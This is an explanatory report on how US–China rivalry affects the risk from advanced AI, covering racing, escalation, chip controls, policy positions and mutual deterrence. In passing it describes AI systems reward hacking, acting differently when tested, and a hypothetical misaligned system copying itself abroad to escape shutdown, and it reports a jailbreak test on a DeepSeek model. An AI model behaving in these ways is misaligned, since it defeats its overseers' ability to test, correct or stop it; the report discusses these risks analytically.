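# US–China relations and the risk from advanced AI

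## How relations between states can change the risk from AI

The United States and China lead the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They are also military and economic rivals, and each government watches what the other country's companies build. Several different kinds of AI disaster might become more likely if relations worsen and less likely if they improve. Researchers and officials disagree about how large that effect is, and some doubt that warmer relations would help at all.

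### Hazards and risk factors

A hazard, such as an asteroid, a pandemic or a nuclear war, causes damage directly. A risk factor raises the chance of disaster in several ways but is not itself a disaster. Medicine has long used this distinction. Cancer and heart attacks kill people, and smoking makes both more likely, so epidemiologists can ask how many deaths would be avoided if nobody smoked.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord applied this way of counting to existential risks, which are threats that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. He treats war between great powers as a risk factor. The opposite of a risk factor is a security factor, a condition that lowers the chance of disaster in several ways. Great-power stability is a natural candidate. Under it, the strongest states expect no war with each other, can talk in a crisis and do not fear sudden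 attack.

Ord guesses that ruling out great-power war for the next hundred years would remove about a tenth of all existential risk in that time, because states would cooperate more and build fewer weapons (80,000 Hours podcast, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*). Ord puts the total risk at one in six, so the reduction would be one in sixty, or between one and two percentage points. Ord rates the danger from asteroids far lower than that, and guesses that climate change, as a risk factor, adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

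These are one philosopher's judgements. The button also abolishes war, whereas a good summit only makes war a little less likely. Ord warns that the shares of different risk factors overlap, so they need not add up to the whole. He also warns that a very broad factor can be a poor choice to work on, because almost everything affects it and any one person's contribution is small.

### Four routes from rivalry to disaster

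The first route is an AI race, in which each side speeds up its AI development because it fears the other will get there first. An American company that had planned three months of safety tests on a new model might stop after three weeks because of a rumour that a Chinese company was about to release something better. The fear is strongest over superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some writers believe whoever builds it first could dominate everyone else, and that in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build it.

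Military escalation, in which a conflict becomes more dangerous, is another risk. During a standoff at sea, an AI system might mistake a flock of birds for an incoming missile and recommend firing back, leaving the commander ninety seconds to decide whether to believe it. Rendall and colleagues worry about this loss of time and about uncertainty over who is stronger. Because AI capability is harder to measure than the number of planes and missiles, two governments could each go into a war expecting to win.

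Governments can also do harm with AI that works as they intend. An intelligence agency might use a model to find flaws in the software that runs the other country's power grid, then leave itself a way to get back in later. A state that expects a conflict has more reason to build such tools and less reason to accept limits on them.

The last route is through accidents that neither government wants. Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It can arise because developers train models with rewards that only roughly match what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect them. Developers can see what a model does, but many different aims could produce the same behaviour. Rendall and colleagues add that frontier systems can frequently detect when they are being tested and sometimes act differently as a result. In the worst case, the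 outcome is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. How likely this is remains disputed. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

Relations between states matter here because software crosses borders. Suppose a misaligned system in Virginia copies itself onto rented servers in Shenzhen. The American engineers cannot switch those servers off. They need Chinese officials to act within hours, and to believe that the story is not a trick. The two governments took a step towards this in September 2026, when, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported, they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for serious incidents. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the name the US government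 now uses for AI in general.)

### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a risk factor can matter as much as a hazard. Suppose the world faces three independent dangers whose chances of causing a disaster are 5%, 2% and 2%. The chance of escaping all three is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 91.2%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 8.8%.

| What changes | Chance of at least one disaster |
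|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% |
| Every danger falls by a quarter | 6.6% |
| One of the 2% dangers disappears | 6.9% |
| The 5% danger disappears | 4.0% |

Better relations that cut every danger by a quarter would therefore do slightly more good than eliminating one of the two smaller dangers. If they cut every danger by only a fifth, eliminating one smaller danger would do more good. Eliminating the largest danger would do much more good than either, so the example gives no general reason to prefer diplomacy to technical work on a single large danger.

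The result also depends on two assumptions. One is that the dangers are independent, which may well be false. For example, a war over Taiwan could set off a reckless race. In the extreme case, where the two smaller disasters happen only if the largest one does, the total chance of disaster is 5%, and removing either of the smaller dangers does not change it.

The other assumption, that the factor acts on all three dangers and in the same direction, matters more in the debate over China. If better relations cut the 5% danger and one of the 2% dangers by a quarter but leave the third alone, the total is about 7.1%, and eliminating a small danger again reduces the total more. Better relations could even make one of the dangers worse. For example, freer trade in chips might help a police force that uses AI to hunt down dissidents. If the third danger rose by half, to 3%, while the other two fell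 by a quarter, the total would be about 8.0%, and most of the benefit would be gone.

### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The strongest in December 2026 come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that every model at the frontier of its capability index from 2023 to about the start of 2026 was also American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

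Chinese companies have caught up most in open-weight models. A model's weights, or parameters, are numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access to the models. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, and its developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

The leading Chinese example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. When Moonshot unveiled it in October, Franzen (2026) expected it to become the world's top open-weight model once the company published the weights in November (*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). It had already passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from ten tests. Artificial Analysis, which runs the index, gives it 55 points and fourth place (*Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The best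 closed models are still well ahead. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the gap at 11 to 12 points on 4 December.

Epoch AI estimated in May that, across all subjects, the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The lag looks somewhat longer in hacking, where it matters a good deal for safety. The UK's AI Security Institute tested leading open-weight models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them four to seven months behind in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind in October.

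In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated a longer gap of six to 12 months for the most dangerous hacking abilities, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers and has an interest in the answer, but government testers have also found a clear gap. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, placed K3.1 Pro's predecessor significantly below the newest frontier models. A fair summary is that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier, with hacking towards the upper end of that range.

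Newspapers often express the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reported 2.7% in April, citing Stanford University's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the gap at 6% for June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3% in October. These figures depend on the choice of tests, and a small difference in score can correspond to a long lag. In data that Epoch AI published in May, the best Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, scored about 152 and the best American model about 159, a difference of roughly 5%. Yet Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored higher than Kimi K2.6 five months before the Chinese model came out.

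The American advantage is clearer in compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs many of the most sought-after chips, and US export controls, which forbid or license sales abroad, limit which of them Chinese firms can buy. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), ChinaTechNews.com's summary of the Bloomberg Intelligence research, describes American developers as spending heavily on plentiful Nvidia chips while Chinese developers look for efficiency. How much that efficiency has contributed is disputed. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts think this is only part of the explanation for China's progress, according to Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026).

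Chinese developers want chips that Washington can withhold, but American developers also depend on a vulnerable supply. Factories in Taiwan, an island that China claims, make a large share of the world's advanced chips, and a war with China could destroy those factories.

### Four views

One group of writers holds that calmer relations would lower the danger by most or all of the four routes, and that governments should seek them for that reason. Another thinks an American lead is safer, because a country that is comfortably ahead has room to be careful and because being overtaken by China would itself be a disaster. A third relies on deterrence, especially Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed situation in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. A fourth group, Chinese officials and researchers, considers the same dangers from within the country that the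 American chip rules target.

Much of the disagreement among the four views is about facts. They differ on whether rivalry makes developers take more risk, and on whether chip controls give more time for safety work or speed up the race and make a war over Taiwan more likely. They also differ on how easily military AI could turn a crisis into a war, and on how much state hacking, model theft and repression would decrease if the rivalry eased. It is also unclear whether either government would believe the other's account of an AI accident, or could check that the other was keeping to an agreed limit. Scenario exercises and forecasts offer some evidence on these questions, but people disagree about how much to trust it.

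## The case that calmer relations lower AI risk

The most fully developed argument for calmer relations is that a country that races to build powerful AI makes itself less safe, even if it wins, and that hostility makes governments more likely to race. This argument rests on national self-interest, so it doesn't require Washington or Beijing to put humanity ahead of the nation.

### Why racing may be a bad bet

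*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work. The paper defines a country as racing when its decisions about AI come mainly from the wish to build AGI first.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin by granting most of what supporters of racing believe. They accept that AGI may arrive soon and that whoever controls it may gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. They also accept that it would be terrible for a rival to have that power, and that the rival is racing or soon will be. On these assumptions the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum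 score the outcomes for one country and revise the scores as their argument proceeds, intending only the order of the scores to be meaningful.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Only we race | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing's supporters are right | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A mutual race is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
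| Cooperation brings gains of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Besides a possible takeover by misaligned AGI, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four other ways AI could kill 100 million people or do comparable harm. Someone could use obedient AGI to seize power. A state could start a war to stop a rival from building AGI. Repeated disruptions could weaken societies until they collapse. People could hand over one decision after another to machines until they no longer govern themselves. Solving alignment would not remove these four dangers. Addressing them requires laws, treaties and new institutions, which take years to build.

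Supporters of racing reply that slower AI progress would also slow safety work, because safety researchers need advanced models to study and may need them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers who would have had twelve months with one generation of models get six. A race also makes it harder to stop when something looks wrong, and a test that finds a model dangerous is of little use if its developer feels unable to delay the release.

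The second revision is to the prize for winning, since a small lead may not be enough to dominate a rival and a large one is hard to keep. A rival can sabotage data centres or steal models. On a five-level security scale, AI companies generally reach level two or three, and only level five would stop a determined attempt at theft by a well-resourced state. Very fast self-improvement by AI systems might produce an overwhelming lead, but it would also make it more likely that no human controlled the resulting systems.

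Neither revision is enough by itself. In the table's third row, racing still never scores worse than holding back, and it scores better if the rival races. The last change matters most, raising the score for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify it by the benefits of shared safety research and common rules, and by the lower chance of military escalation. Each country now does best by matching the other's choice, which game theorists call a stag hunt, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. Taking the scores literally, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. In the first row, it should race however confident it is that its rival will hold back. Better relations could therefore matter a great deal in a stag hunt but hardly at all in a prisoner's dilemma.

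The weak point in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument is that, as they acknowledge, they do not assess how likely the necessary cooperation is. They also take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race regardless. They consider that case unrealistic, partly because they saw no AGI race under way in July 2025: governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and many frontier models were open-weight. They allow that threats of sabotage might buy time as a supplement to cooperation, but they are unsure whether the gain would justify the risk of war.

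### How the three risks feed one another

Rendall and colleagues bring the argument into the study of international relations. Two of the three researchers also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the new paper develops the earlier one's argument more than it independently confirms it. They consider the risks of losing the race, war, and loss of control.

A government that fears a permanent defeat will accept dangers it would otherwise refuse. Rendall and colleagues quote a comparison with the Cold War slogan "better dead than red": officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind. But a country that won the race and lost control of its AI would not gain the power it raced for. The same fear can also lead to war, since states have sometimes attacked a rival before it could grow too strong.

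Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack the other's data centres today, because both have nuclear weapons and leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That could change if one side's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

They believe China is not yet racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States could provoke the race it fears. They therefore recommend that it pursue joint safety research with China, support Chinese participation in international safety forums, and share alignment methods even without a deal, since no country benefits when its rival loses control of its AI.

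### Clare's estimates of great-power war

In 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, Stephen Clare puts the chance of a war between great powers before 2050 at about one in three. He starts from the average over the past five centuries, which was about two such wars per century, or a 2% chance each year. At that rate, the chance of getting from 1945 to 2022 without one was 21%. The long peace might be luck, or nuclear weapons and trade might have made war rarer.

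*How likely is World War III?* (Clare 2022) gives some weight to both explanations. Clare began with 65% confidence that the risk had not changed and 35% that it had fallen by four-fifths, to 0.4% a year. Seventy-seven years of peace are far more likely if the risk has fallen (73% against 21%), which roughly reverses the two weights. The new weights give a 45% chance of a great-power war by 2100, or about 22% by 2050 if the risk is spread evenly. The later one-in-three figure covers any war with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year and at least one of the United States, China, Russia and India on each side, not just a war between the United States and China. For that pair, Clare cites the June 2023 combined forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave a 17% chance of war before 2035.

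Clare's figures for the consequences of war are much less certain. A statistical model of past wars gives each new war at least a one-in-3,300 chance of killing everyone, or about 1.5% over a century with 50 wars. Clare thinks this is too high, because it extrapolates to a war more than 100 times larger than the Second World War. In *How bad could a war get?*, Clare and Martin (2022) had already called Clare's earlier estimate of just under 1% simple and rough. Adding up guesses for each type of weapon gives only 0.025%. Clare settles on a range of 0.025% to 1% for extinction, and doubles it to between 0.05% and 2% to include other lasting damage to humanity's future.

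The top of that range is 40 times the bottom, and the range includes only the harm that war does directly. Clare believes that tension short of war also makes new technology more dangerous. That effect matters most here, but he does not estimate its size.

He is also pessimistic about how much anyone can do. He guesses that lowering the chance of great-power conflict is at least ten times harder than lowering a specific risk, such as a biological catastrophe, by the same amount. By his count, calmer relations would reduce about five risks at once, which makes up only half the difference. But this is advice for people choosing a career, and a president who can call a summit is in a different position.

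### What less hostility would change

The evidence is uneven across the four routes from rivalry to disaster.

A government that is less afraid of being overtaken in a race can accept delays for safety. For AI, the support for this link comes from arguments, some of which use formal models of races, while the observed case is the nuclear arms race. The world had about 300 nuclear warheads in 1950 and more than 64,000 in 1986, and 80,000 Hours notes that mistaken American estimates of a growing Soviet lead helped to drive the early build-up.

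There is stronger historical evidence that calmer relations reduce the risk of military escalation. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace because its pilot made a navigation error near the North Pole. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters armed with nuclear weapons took off to protect it. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy asking whether the flight was a provocation. He would have had less reason to suspect this if relations had been calmer. It is reasonable to infer that leaders would interpret an AI system's error in the same way.

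The case is weaker for deliberate harm by states, although states that fear war less should prepare less for sabotage. The Soviet Union's search for military advantage led it to develop biological weapons for decades, and accidental releases killed dozens of people. The programme continued after 1972, when relations thawed and the Soviet Union signed both the treaty banning such weapons and an agreement with the United States to limit missile defences. There is even less reason to expect better relations with Washington to change how Beijing uses AI against dissidents at home.

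Less hostility should make it easier for the two countries to warn each other about an accident and work together on a fix. Two events illustrate the link between relations and cooperation. In 2022 China broke off climate talks with the United States in protest at American diplomacy over Taiwan. In September 2026, the two governments announced the AI incident channel and faster work on military crisis communications after a three-day summit at which President Trump was remarkably warm towards Xi Jinping, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. Wu also reported no major breakthroughs and few details in the Chinese statement. People still disagree about whether such arrangements would prevent a disaster.

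Countries may not need to be friends to cooperate on safety, since even bitter rivals can share safety technology when each fears the other's accidents. During the Cold War, as Rendall and colleagues point out, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### Could good relations speed up AI?

Friendlier governments might let Nvidia sell its best chips to Chinese firms and let researchers move easily between Beijing and San Francisco. More companies could then work at the frontier, and new methods would spread sooner. By Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own reasoning, this would leave less time to make each generation of models safe. Two of their signs that no race was under way, mobile researchers and open-weight models, can also speed up AI progress.

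One reply is that relations can become calmer without a deal on chips. The September summit extended a trade truce by two months, and the two sides kept working towards lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods. According to Wu, most of the tariff cuts are for non-sensitive products such as farm goods and holiday decorations. The governments agreed on an AI channel at the same summit, so they can make at least modest safety arrangements without opening the chip trade. Beijing might want more in return for larger concessions.

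Another reply is that ending a race could give researchers more time than freer trade would take away. Suppose they have twelve months with each generation of models when nobody races, and six when both countries do. If better relations ended the race but freer trade made development 25% faster, they would have 9.6 months, still well above six. But American companies also race one another, and would continue if China stopped. If rivalry with China makes them only 10% faster, ending it while freer trade adds 25% would leave researchers with less time than before. The objection cannot be dismissed without knowing how much of the current speed comes from the rivalry between the two countries.

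### Does AI progress sour relations?

The other objection is that the case has cause and effect backwards. Perhaps AI progress makes the two governments hostile, and a summit would not address that cause. 80,000 Hours cites American chip controls as evidence of tension over AI. It also gives a reason to expect more tension: countries bargain according to their strength, so a deal that looks fair today can become unacceptable to whichever side gains strength faster.

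Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* takes this further, using the political scientist James Fearon's explanation of why rational states fight. War destroys things the two sides could have divided, so they should prefer a bargain. They may fail to reach one because each hides its true strength, or because neither can guarantee that it will keep its word. Delaney thinks both problems, especially the lack of guarantees, create a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one state builds superintelligence. Beijing would have little reason to trust an American promise not to exploit such a system, since the system would give Washington the power to break that promise.

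If AI progress is itself a source of tension between the US and China, goodwill alone may not be enough. Diplomacy could still help. If AI progress makes each government more fearful, and fear makes each build faster, then reassurance at any point slows the cycle. Agreements about AI should do more than general friendliness because they address the source of the fear.

AI progress can also bring governments together. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that the September agreement followed weeks of growing calls from prominent people in technology and politics for stricter AI regulation. The timing does not prove that those calls caused the agreement, and the two leaders had many other issues to discuss. Alarm about AI could also make conflict more likely, because a leader who comes to believe in superintelligence has a new reason to strike before the other side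 builds it, as well as a new reason to cooperate on safety.

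## The case that an American lead is the safer course

Many people who want the United States to stay ahead agree with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum that a close race is dangerous, but they disagree about the remedy. Two closely matched countries could both slow down only if each trusted the other, while a country with a long lead could slow down on its own. Supporters of a long lead add that it matters a great deal which country has it.

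### Aschenbrenner's version

The best-known early statement is a long essay by a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, expected AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence soon afterwards. He compared the military effect to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because automated researchers would get through decades of weapons development in that time. He thought it could even defeat a nuclear deterrent, for example by finding hidden submarines. (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning would bring this much power.)

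Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or join a coup. Aschenbrenner argued that a ruler with an obedient robot army would not have that problem, and might never lose power. He wrote that he wanted a society able to notice and correct its mistakes because he did not know what the right values were. He also admitted that he did not know the intentions of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), and pointed instead to its record in Xinjiang and Hong Kong.

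A lead would also give developers time for safety work. Aschenbrenner thought they might need to stop for six months at the most dangerous point, or move a large share of their compute from building better models to making them safe. A two-year lead would let them do this and stay ahead, but with a two-month lead they would have no margin and would almost certainly press on.

Aschenbrenner dismissed a treaty between equals as fanciful. The arms reductions of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of nuclear warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. In AI, a secret programme that got a few months ahead might prove decisive, and both sides would know it. He therefore proposed that the United States offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win the race. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful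 benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. His model was the nuclear non-proliferation system, which American power helped to enforce.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar argument. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he suggested that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe. He said a country can stay ahead by speeding up, which leaves less time for care, or by holding its rival back. He preferred to hold China back with export controls, although he said this might not work.

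A year later, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* described a coalition of democracies strong enough to contain autocracies. He argued that denying China chips and chip-making machines would give the coalition a buffer of a few years, which it could use to build AI more carefully. Among those who might use AI to seize or keep power, he ranked the CCP as the greatest danger and democratic governments second, and he also listed AI companies, including his own. He wanted democracies to arm themselves with AI but never to use it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home.

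The same essay contains an objection to relying on calm relations. Even if the two countries had equally powerful AI and lived in peace, the Chinese government could use its systems to make opposition impossible, and its citizens would have nothing comparable to resist with. The objection has some force, but an American lead would help those citizens only if it limited the AI Beijing could build or gave Washington influence over how Beijing used it.

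Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, set a target of a 12-to-24-month American lead. It put the lead at the time at several months or more. Anthropic fears that a closer race would make companies skip safety tests and governments put off regulation. It also distrusts Chinese developers' current practices, because only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations by 2025. When a US government testing centre used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures support the claim that it matters who is ahead, though labs may also run safety tests they don't publish. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it would also gain from tighter limits on their chips.

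Amodei now puts more weight on caution than he did in January, when he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" and saw a way to only "slight moderation". By September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models, partly because AI had advanced so quickly since the summer. He still wanted to hold China back. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he had used the essay to ask Washington to refuse to sell China powerful chips and to stop Chinese companies renting them abroad.

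### Winning as the goal

The Trump administration talks about the lead differently. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*, and its opening statement, which Chiang reproduces, makes "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance a national security imperative. *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) lists more than 90 federal actions and promises that victory will bring a "golden age" of prosperity and security. The plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security (Ford, 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*). Although one pillar covers security, the plan's stated aim is supremacy, and it does not suggest giving up the lead later.

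Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who helps to run both AI policy and economic relations with China, has made this case all year. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026)). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI* (2026)). On 20 November, after the third Trump–Xi meeting of the year, he argued that American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that hackers were already using (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

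Bessent is open to talks with China. He told an audience in New York on 10 November that the two governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But he sees the lead mainly as a source of bargaining power, and a country can use a lead that way without ever slowing down. In May he said that he would not expect any AI talks if China were ahead, and that the United States would set its own best practices and "roll those out to the world" (The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

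The supporters of a lead would therefore judge the same outcome differently.

| Position | Use of the lead | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Pauses at dangerous moments, then a deal from strength | Superintelligence stays under control and China accepts common rules |
| Amodei and Anthropic | More careful development and better terms in talks | Democracies are one to two years ahead in 2028 and limit their own use of AI |
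| AI Action Plan | Prosperity and national security | Nobody challenges American dominance |
| Bessent | Defence and bargaining power | American labs stay ahead and other countries adopt American practices |

Suppose an American company skips its safety tests, releases a model a month early and keeps the country ahead. That month is a gain by the Action Plan's main measure but not by Amodei's, because the company has wasted the time that the lead was meant to provide.

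It is also unclear how long a country needs to lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but asks which abilities it must lead in, by how much and for how long. Anthropic rejects the word "race" because it expects a continuing contest with no finish line. That expectation seems realistic, but it makes the promise to be cautious later harder to rely on, since there will always be a reason to keep the lead for another year.

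### Has anyone promised to spend a lead?

Aschenbrenner's 2024 claim that no lab had shown much willingness to make costly sacrifices for safety is no longer quite true. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that the company had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

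But no single company controls the American lead over China. If OpenAI pauses for three months, Anthropic or Google will probably benefit. Each company's lead over its nearest American competitor is usually much shorter than the country's lead over China, so a company acting alone can slow down very little before a competitor catches up. All the leading American developers would have to slow down together to use the national lead.

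Amodei's answer, as he told ChinaTalk, is that American companies are all subject to the same law, whereas no authority stands above the United States and China. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed a law in June 2026 under which independent testers would examine the largest models for dangers in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed. The law would replace a general promise to be careful with a rule that could delay a release.

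President Trump has shown little interest in going that far. In September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. Before meeting Xi that month, he wrote of AI that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". Others object to any slowdown while China is close behind. Leavy (2026) took Trump's side against Amodei in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. In Congress, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee has called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the AI contest (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). Companies have made some promises to slow down, but a binding rule would probably need the president's support.

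### What if the lead is only a few months?

Amodei's example works well if the US lead is two years, because using six months of it leaves 18. Anthropic's target lead of 12 to 24 months would leave six to 18. But Epoch AI's average gap of seven months would leave only one month, and the shortest gap, four months, would put China two months ahead.

This arithmetic assumes that Chinese developers would continue at the same speed, which may be too pessimistic. Anthropic believes they stay close partly by training on the outputs of American models. If so, they would have less to copy when American companies held back new releases, and a six-month delay would shorten the lead by less than six months. How much less depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying, which is disputed.

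A lead of a few months might also matter more in future than it does now. Aschenbrenner argued that if AI systems began to improve themselves quickly, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from far superior ones. A short lead would then be more valuable but also harder to give up, because a president who believed that seven months was enough to dominate China would also believe that losing seven months was enough for China to dominate the United States.

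Supporters of an American lead reply that if the lead is short, it should be lengthened through better security against theft and tighter chip controls, though the effects of chip controls are much disputed. The reply is fair, but it means the safety benefit depends on a longer lead than the United States now has. Aschenbrenner also expected open models to fade, which *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) counts as his clearest miss. Anyone can now download models only months behind the best, so a country that pauses must consider more than one rival.

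### Telling a rival that it must lose

Aschenbrenner expected a country about to lose to have "tremendous" incentives to strike first, because it would have only a short time in which to disable the leader's data centres. He proposed offering China generous terms once it knew it could not win. But a Chinese government in that position would have the strongest reason to attack and, for the reason Delaney gives, little reason to trust an American promise of non-interference.

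Describing AI as a struggle for national survival may also do harm. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that such warnings help create the dangerous race they describe. Beijing's response to Amodei's September essay gives this some support. Amodei proposed that the leading American companies slow down, which ought to have been welcome in China, but he also asked Washington to keep chips from China. Stan reported that China's commerce ministry called the essay a Cold War script.

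Supporters of a lead can point out that open competition did not prevent a limited agreement between the two governments. On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi met later that week and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. However, this agreement required neither country to slow down or accept second place.

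Bessent goes further, saying that China is willing to talk because the United States is ahead. The history only partly supports this. American models were also ahead in 2023 and 2024, yet in early 2025 Amodei believed that Chinese officials had shown little interest in talks on AI safety. A supporter could answer that the lead became impossible to ignore only in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability. One Chinese analyst, quoted by Anthropic, compared it to a Gatling gun facing people who were still sharpening their swords. The two governments agreed to hold formal AI talks the following month. Beijing may have agreed because it feared falling behind, but it may also have feared what such models could do in anyone's hands.

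## The case for stability through mutual deterrence

A government that expects to lose the race for superintelligence has a reason to attack before its rival wins. Supporters of an American lead have to hope that China would not do so. Other writers expect that either government would attack if it were losing, and think this could keep the peace. If each knew that the other would sabotage any bid for permanent dominance, neither would gain by making one. Each government would need to be able to see and damage the other's AI projects, but they would not need to trust each other.

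### The argument of *Superintelligence Strategy*

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang named this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of designing their successors. If an American company started one and it went well, the United States might gain a decisive military lead within months. If the company lost control, the resulting system would endanger China as much as America. Chinese leaders would have a strong reason to stop the project in either case, and American leaders would have the same reason to stop a Chinese one.

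Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the responses as an escalation ladder. Spies first find out what the rival is building. Hackers or insiders then secretly degrade the training of its models. Next come open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, at the top, threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. Starting with the milder steps gives the rival a chance to back down. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that today's projects are easy targets, because frontier models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to hide easily underground, and most AI companies have weak security.

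To keep the arrangement stable, each government would have to explain what would provoke it and how it would respond. Both would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and neither would fortify them heavily. Inspections would help each side distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs a chatbot.

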